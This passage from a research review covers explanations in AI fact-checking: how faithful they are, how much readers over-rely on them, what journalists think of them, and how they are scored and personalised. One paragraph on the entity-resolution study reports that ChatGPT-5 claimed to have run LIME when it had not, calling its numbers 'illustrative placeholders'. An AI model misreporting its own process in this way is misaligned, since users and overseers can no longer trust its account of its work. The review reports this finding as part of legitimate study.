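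Faithfulness could also differ between the labels a model gets right and those it gets wrong. The best recent figures come from entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two database records, such as those for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, describe the same thing. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three models explain each decision by scoring how much each part of the records contributed to it. They then removed the highest-scoring parts and measured how quickly performance fell. A lower result indicates a more faithful explanation, because performance should fall quickly when the removed parts mattered to the decision.

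The table shows the average result for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, so a negative number means explanations of right answers appeared more faithful.

| Model | Prompt | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No examples | −0.471 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Step-by-step reasoning | −0.480 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ten worked examples | −0.090 |
| ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B | All three prompts | Between −0.05 and 0 |

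The difference is very large for Claude with two of the prompts. If this also happened in fact verification, explanations would be least faithful when a reader most needed to find out what had gone wrong. But the other two models show almost no difference, so this isn't a general rule about language models.

Some of Claude's gap may come from the measure, which normally tracks changes in the F1 score, a comparison of the model's answers with the correct ones. When an answer is wrong, removing the part of the input that caused the mistake can correct it and raise the F1 score, which would make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. Teofili and colleagues don't describe an adjustment for this. The explanations were also lists of scores, not sentences, and the task involved no claim or evidence.

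The study includes a more direct case of a model misdescribing its own work. When the researchers asked each model how it had calculated its scores, ChatGPT-5 usually said it had run LIME, a method that repeatedly removes parts of the input and fits a simple formula to the resulting answers. It hadn't done so, and in several responses it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude usually described a rough comparison of the two records and said it had not run the full method.

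### Does fact verification need faithful explanations?

There is a good argument that an explanation need not reflect how the model reached its label. If a reader wants to know whether a bridge reopened in May, and the explanation points to a notice that gives the date, the reader can check the explanation against the notice. Whether the notice supports the claim doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the label. People treat human work the same way. A mathematical proof is valid even if its author first guessed the result, and the strength of a newspaper's fact-check depends on its sources, whatever made the journalist suspicious.

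On this view, researchers should spend their effort checking that explanations are grounded and complete. This is difficult, but people can read the texts involved. Faithfulness is harder to check because it concerns a process that no one can observe directly, and the available tests often do no better than chance.

The argument is strongest when the evidence is short, the explanation states every step, and someone checks it. It is weaker when the evidence is incomplete or the conclusion needs judgement, as in AVeriTeC's vaccination example. A model that chose "refuted" for a bad reason can often find true statements that make the label look sensible. Each statement may be supported by evidence even though the explanation omits a source that contradicts the label.

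Users also rely on systems for claims they haven't checked. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model and hide how it fails. The two Llama models that Deng and colleagues trained on FEVER had almost the same accuracy until the researchers deleted the evidence. If both had written grounded explanations, a reader could have found every explanation satisfactory without learning that one model barely depended on the evidence. That model would be riskier to use on a new claim whose wording suggested the wrong label.

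This reply shows why someone needs to know what a model's labels depend on, but not that they have to learn it from the explanation. Deng and colleagues found the difference by deleting evidence and checking whether the labels changed, without reading any explanations. A developer can test the influence of negative words, dates or a speaker's name in the same way, but only if they think to change them, so faithful explanations would be most valuable for the influences that nobody thought to test.

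A grounded and complete explanation is usually enough for a single published verdict if a person checks it against the evidence. But when a system labels thousands of claims with little supervision, such explanations aren't enough, and direct tests of the labels are currently a safer basis for trust than the model's account of its reasoning.

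## Reader studies: do explanations help people catch wrong verdicts?

A grounded explanation protects readers only if they check it and can tell when the label is wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* by asking 80 crowd workers whether claims were true or false. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset in which people wrote claims to fool others, and each claim needed at least two Wikipedia sentences to check.

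Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true. Five groups of 16 workers saw different material: the claim alone, ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation that ChatGPT wrote from those passages, the passages and that explanation together, or ChatGPT's arguments for both sides. The explanations gave the right label for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often workers were right, split by whether the explanation's label was right.

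| What people saw | ChatGPT's label was right | ChatGPT's label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation accepted the wrong label about two-thirds of the time and did worse than people who saw only the claim. These claims were also harder, since people who read passages did worse on them too, but that doesn't explain why people did worse with an explanation than with the claim alone.

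The overall averages don't show this. People got 74% right with explanations and 73% with passages, and they spent about one minute per claim with explanations, compared with two and a half with passages. But they would have got about 78% right by copying ChatGPT's label every time.

The near tie depends on how often the model is right. If that share is a, and people's accuracy in each column stays the same, the expected results are:

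accuracy with explanations = 0.87a + 0.35(1 − a)
accuracy with passages = 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a)

The two are equal when the model's accuracy, a, is about 0.70. Above that, explanations look better on average, even if people catch no more of the model's mistakes.

People who caught a mistake from the explanation alone most often did so by noticing that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. The model was GPT-3.5, and newer models may give readers fewer such clues when they are wrong.

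### Arguing both sides

Si and colleagues tried two-sided explanations because a reader who sees only one argument has little reason to doubt it. ChatGPT wrote one paragraph on why the claim was true and another on why it was false. This raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% where the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where it was right. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so the loss outweighs the gain.

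A language model can argue well for something false. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The paragraph against it correctly ranked him fifth, while the paragraph in favour stated that he was third, so a reader who didn't know the answer had to choose between two confident statements.

This condition also left out ChatGPT's own label, which the ordinary explanation included. The experiment therefore can't show whether people relied on the model less because they saw both arguments or because they no longer had a single answer to copy.

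Adding passages to the ordinary explanation didn't clearly help either. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 43% with the passages and 35% without them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But with only 16 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Evidence one click away

The closest later test is *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which gave 208 people eight claims each. Each claim came with a label from a Qwen model, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could click to open. Half the labels were wrong. One group saw reasons for the label, and another saw reasons for the model's uncertainty. A third group saw only a sentence restating the label and certainty score.

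Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the model's prediction and doing more research. They didn't have to decide whether the claim was true. Warren and colleagues switched to this task after early testers read the evidence and ignored the model.

| Explanation | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions | Difference | Rated helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
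| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points | 3.32 |
| Reasons for the label | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points | 3.88 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points | 3.80 |

The fourth column matters most because it shows how well people told right predictions from wrong ones, and it hardly changes. People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, but neither made them noticeably better at spotting mistakes.

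Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people can see the evidence. That is plausible, since all but three participants opened at least one document. But every group had the evidence, so the study can't show that access to it prevented over-reliance. The differences between groups were not significant, but giving reasons for the label could still have slightly increased over-reliance. The over-reliance rates also can't be compared with the 65% in the ChatGPT experiment, where people couldn't ask for more research.

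Explanations did reduce how much people read. In the group without them, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. People who trusted the system more also tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. Readers who find an explanation satisfying may therefore miss a mistake because they don't check the evidence.

*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) reports more encouraging results from two online experiments, on Covid-19 and politics. Explanations generally helped people detect misinformation, but the effect depended on whether the explanations based on content agreed with those based on social information. People can still over-rely on explanations that help on average, as happened with ChatGPT.

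### What people rate and what they get right

Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, measured both participants' opinions and their performance. They showed participants news articles with an AI system's rating of how truthful each one was. One version had no explanation, one highlighted influential passages and gave a readability score, and one had an explanation written by humans, who drew on Snopes to simulate a very good system.

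Participants rated both written explanations and highlights as significantly more useful and understandable than no explanation. Written explanations averaged 6.3 for usefulness and highlights 6.1, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had seen no explanation were about twice as likely as the others to ask for one afterwards.

The study measured performance by how accurately people judged the articles, and those results are much less clear. Median accuracy was highest with written explanations, but individual results also varied more. Schmitt and colleagues report no significance test for accuracy and don't separate cases where the AI's rating was right from cases where it was wrong. They write in one place that explanations contributed to better performance and in another that explanations do not necessarily improve it. Participants' ratings are good evidence that people like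 explanations, but the accuracy results do not show whether explanations help them catch errors.

Journalists may also respond differently from other readers. Warren and colleagues' 2025 paper on fact-checkers' needs cites *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) as finding that written explanations improved laypeople's performance but not journalists'. That work involved over 400 crowd workers and 27 journalists, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute. *Beyond Transparency* gives 406 participants in one place and 433 in another, a difference of 27, so the two papers probably share participants. Yet the later paper, *Beyond Transparency*, reports higher median accuracy with written explanations for both groups. Neither result is secure with so few journalists.

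For *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (2025), Altoe, Pinto and Pinto recruited a much larger group of 103 professional journalists, 93% of whom had fact-checking experience. The paper's system turns a claim into ten yes-or-no questions, searches the web for answers and chooses a label from the number of "yes", "no" and "unverified" answers. It then writes an article and a summary. The journalists rated the process and its output for five claims.

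| What the journalists rated | Average out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The questions | 3.86 |
| The answers and their explanations | 3.65 |
| How fully the summary covers the claim | 3.60 |
| How well the summary supports the label | 3.57 |
| Factual agreement with a fact-checker's summary | 3.39 |
| Credibility compared with a fact-checker's summary | 3.69 |

In 60% of the comparisons, the journalists found the machine's summary more credible and rigorous than the human one, and in another 21% they found the two equal. But they judged the summaries factually aligned in only 67% of ratings. If both questions cover the same comparisons, then in at least 14% of them a journalist judged the machine's summary at least as credible as the fact-checker's but not factually aligned with it. The ratings don't show which summary was wrong in those cases.

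The study tests only the software's performance. On a mixed set of claims from three fact-checking organisations, its final version scored 70%, counting a label as correct even if it was one step away on the scale. The journalists never had to accept or reject a label, so their favourable ratings don't show whether they would have noticed the errors. Like the expert ratings in M2-Verify, these ratings measure opinions of the text.

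### What fact-checkers ask for

Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers. Nine brought up replicability, and nine wanted to be able to verify a system's output. Several favoured free tools partly because readers could use them too. They also preferred primary sources, such as court records and official data, whereas automated systems often rely on news reports or existing fact-checks.

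Eight participants wanted uncertainty explained. A Polish fact-checker said a score such as 70% would make him more sceptical on its own, but a reason for the uncertainty would be very useful. His example was data from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted.

The uncertainty explanations in the 2026 experiment fall short of this. One claim was that a windmill can never repay the energy used to build it, and one piece of evidence had a headline denying that a professor had said so ("No, a professor didn't say ..."). Because the headline repeated the words "never generate", the model's explanation counted it as partly agreeing with the claim. This may accurately describe what lowered the model's certainty, but it gives the reader no good reason to doubt the label. Some participants found these explanations confusing.

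The form of a good explanation also depends on the label. For a false claim, the fact-checkers show what is wrong and where the error came from. For a misleading one, they explain what it leaves out. When they can't settle a claim, some drop it, while others publish the evidence and let readers decide.

Only three of the ten fact-checkers raised faithfulness. Their own articles don't fully record how they reached a verdict either. One described research as chaotic and the published story as a step-by-step version of it.

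### FinGrAct: error, correction and source

Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2025), in *FinGrAct*, try to score whether an explanation gives readers something they can use. They call this actionability: the explanation should name the error in a false claim, supply the correct fact and cite a source. GPT-4 does most of the work:

1. It splits the claim into parts and compares them with the evidence. For each false part, it records the error and the correction.
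2. It checks whether the explanation names each error and gives each correction.
3. A separate program downloads and summarizes any linked pages. GPT-4 then judges whether the links work, are relevant and support the corrections.
4. Naming the errors and correcting them each earn 2 points if complete, 1 if partial and 0 if absent. Links earn up to 2 more: 1 for working, 0.5 for relevance and 0.5 for support. Multiplying the total by 5/6 gives a score out of 5.

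In the earlier net income example, the claim's only error is the 12% rise, which should be 8%. System A identifies the error and gives 8%, so it earns 4 points, or 3.3 out of 5. Systems B and C also reject the 12% rise, but B reports a fall and C gives 4%, so each earns 2 points, or 1.7. If GPT-4 judges them correctly, A ranks first, whereas word overlap ranked it last. A link to the annual report would raise A to 5.

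Eldifrawi and colleagues compared FinGrAct's scores with those of three trained master's students on 203 explanations of false or partly true claims. The Pearson correlation was 0.46 when GPT-4 judged links from memory and 0.52 when it could read the pages. Two general-purpose LLM judges, Prometheus and G-Eval, reached 0.41 and 0.21 with the same access to the pages. FinGrAct made some of its mistakes because the downloading program couldn't read content that was in images or loaded by scripts.

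The comparison favours FinGrAct because the students followed almost the same scoring rules as it does. The students agreed closely (Krippendorff's α of 0.863), which shows that the rules are clear, but not that high-scoring explanations help people. No one tested whether readers made better decisions with the explanations.

FinGrAct also has no score for true claims, because its formula divides by the number of false parts in the claim. It therefore isn't designed to grade cases where a system wrongly calls a true claim false and invents a correction with a link, which is where over-reliance does most harm.

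### Adapting an explanation to its reader

*Same Verdict, Different Readers* (Wen, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) describes PERPL, a system that rewrites an existing explanation for a particular reader. It receives the claim, label, evidence, original explanation and a profile covering the reader's age, education, interests, news habits and thinking style.

To create training data, a language model writes four versions of each explanation. One is direct, one is organized around the evidence, one is organized around the reasoning, and one is in plain language. A second model, the fidelity auditor, checks that each version preserves the meaning of the label, states only what the evidence supports and doesn't overstate that evidence. A third model stands in for the reader and picks the version it prefers. It sees the versions in four different orders, and its choice counts only if it picks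 the same version at least three times. A small Qwen model is then trained to write what each kind of reader prefers.

Wen and colleagues tested the rewriting on 271 claims, with ten invented readers for each claim. Three language models audited the rewrites by majority vote. The models also compared the rewrites with the originals while taking the role of the invented reader.

| Rewriter | Passed the audit | Passed and preferred to the original |
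|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model before training | 74.0% | 51.2% |
| PERPL, the same model after training | 95.8% | 86.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 85.1% |

The separate audit is useful because judging the rewrites by preference alone would miss some errors. The simulated readers preferred Claude's rewrites to the originals 83% to 86% of the time, but about one in six rewrites failed the audit.

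No human readers took part, so it's unknown whether real people with these profiles would want these versions. For the claim that plants can absorb all the extra carbon dioxide, a reader described as deliberate gets several sentences on what the evidence does and doesn't establish, while one described as intuitive gets the label and a single sentence, with no source. Shortening an explanation this much can leave its meaning intact, but it removes details that might reveal a mistake.

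The simulated readers are also asked which version would best help them "understand and accept" the conclusion. The rewriter takes the label as given. If the label were wrong, the auditor might detect a conflict with the evidence, but if it didn't, the reader would receive the wrong conclusion in the form they found easiest to accept. Wen and colleagues plan to collect preferences from real readers, but measuring this risk would require showing people some wrong labels and counting how many they reject.
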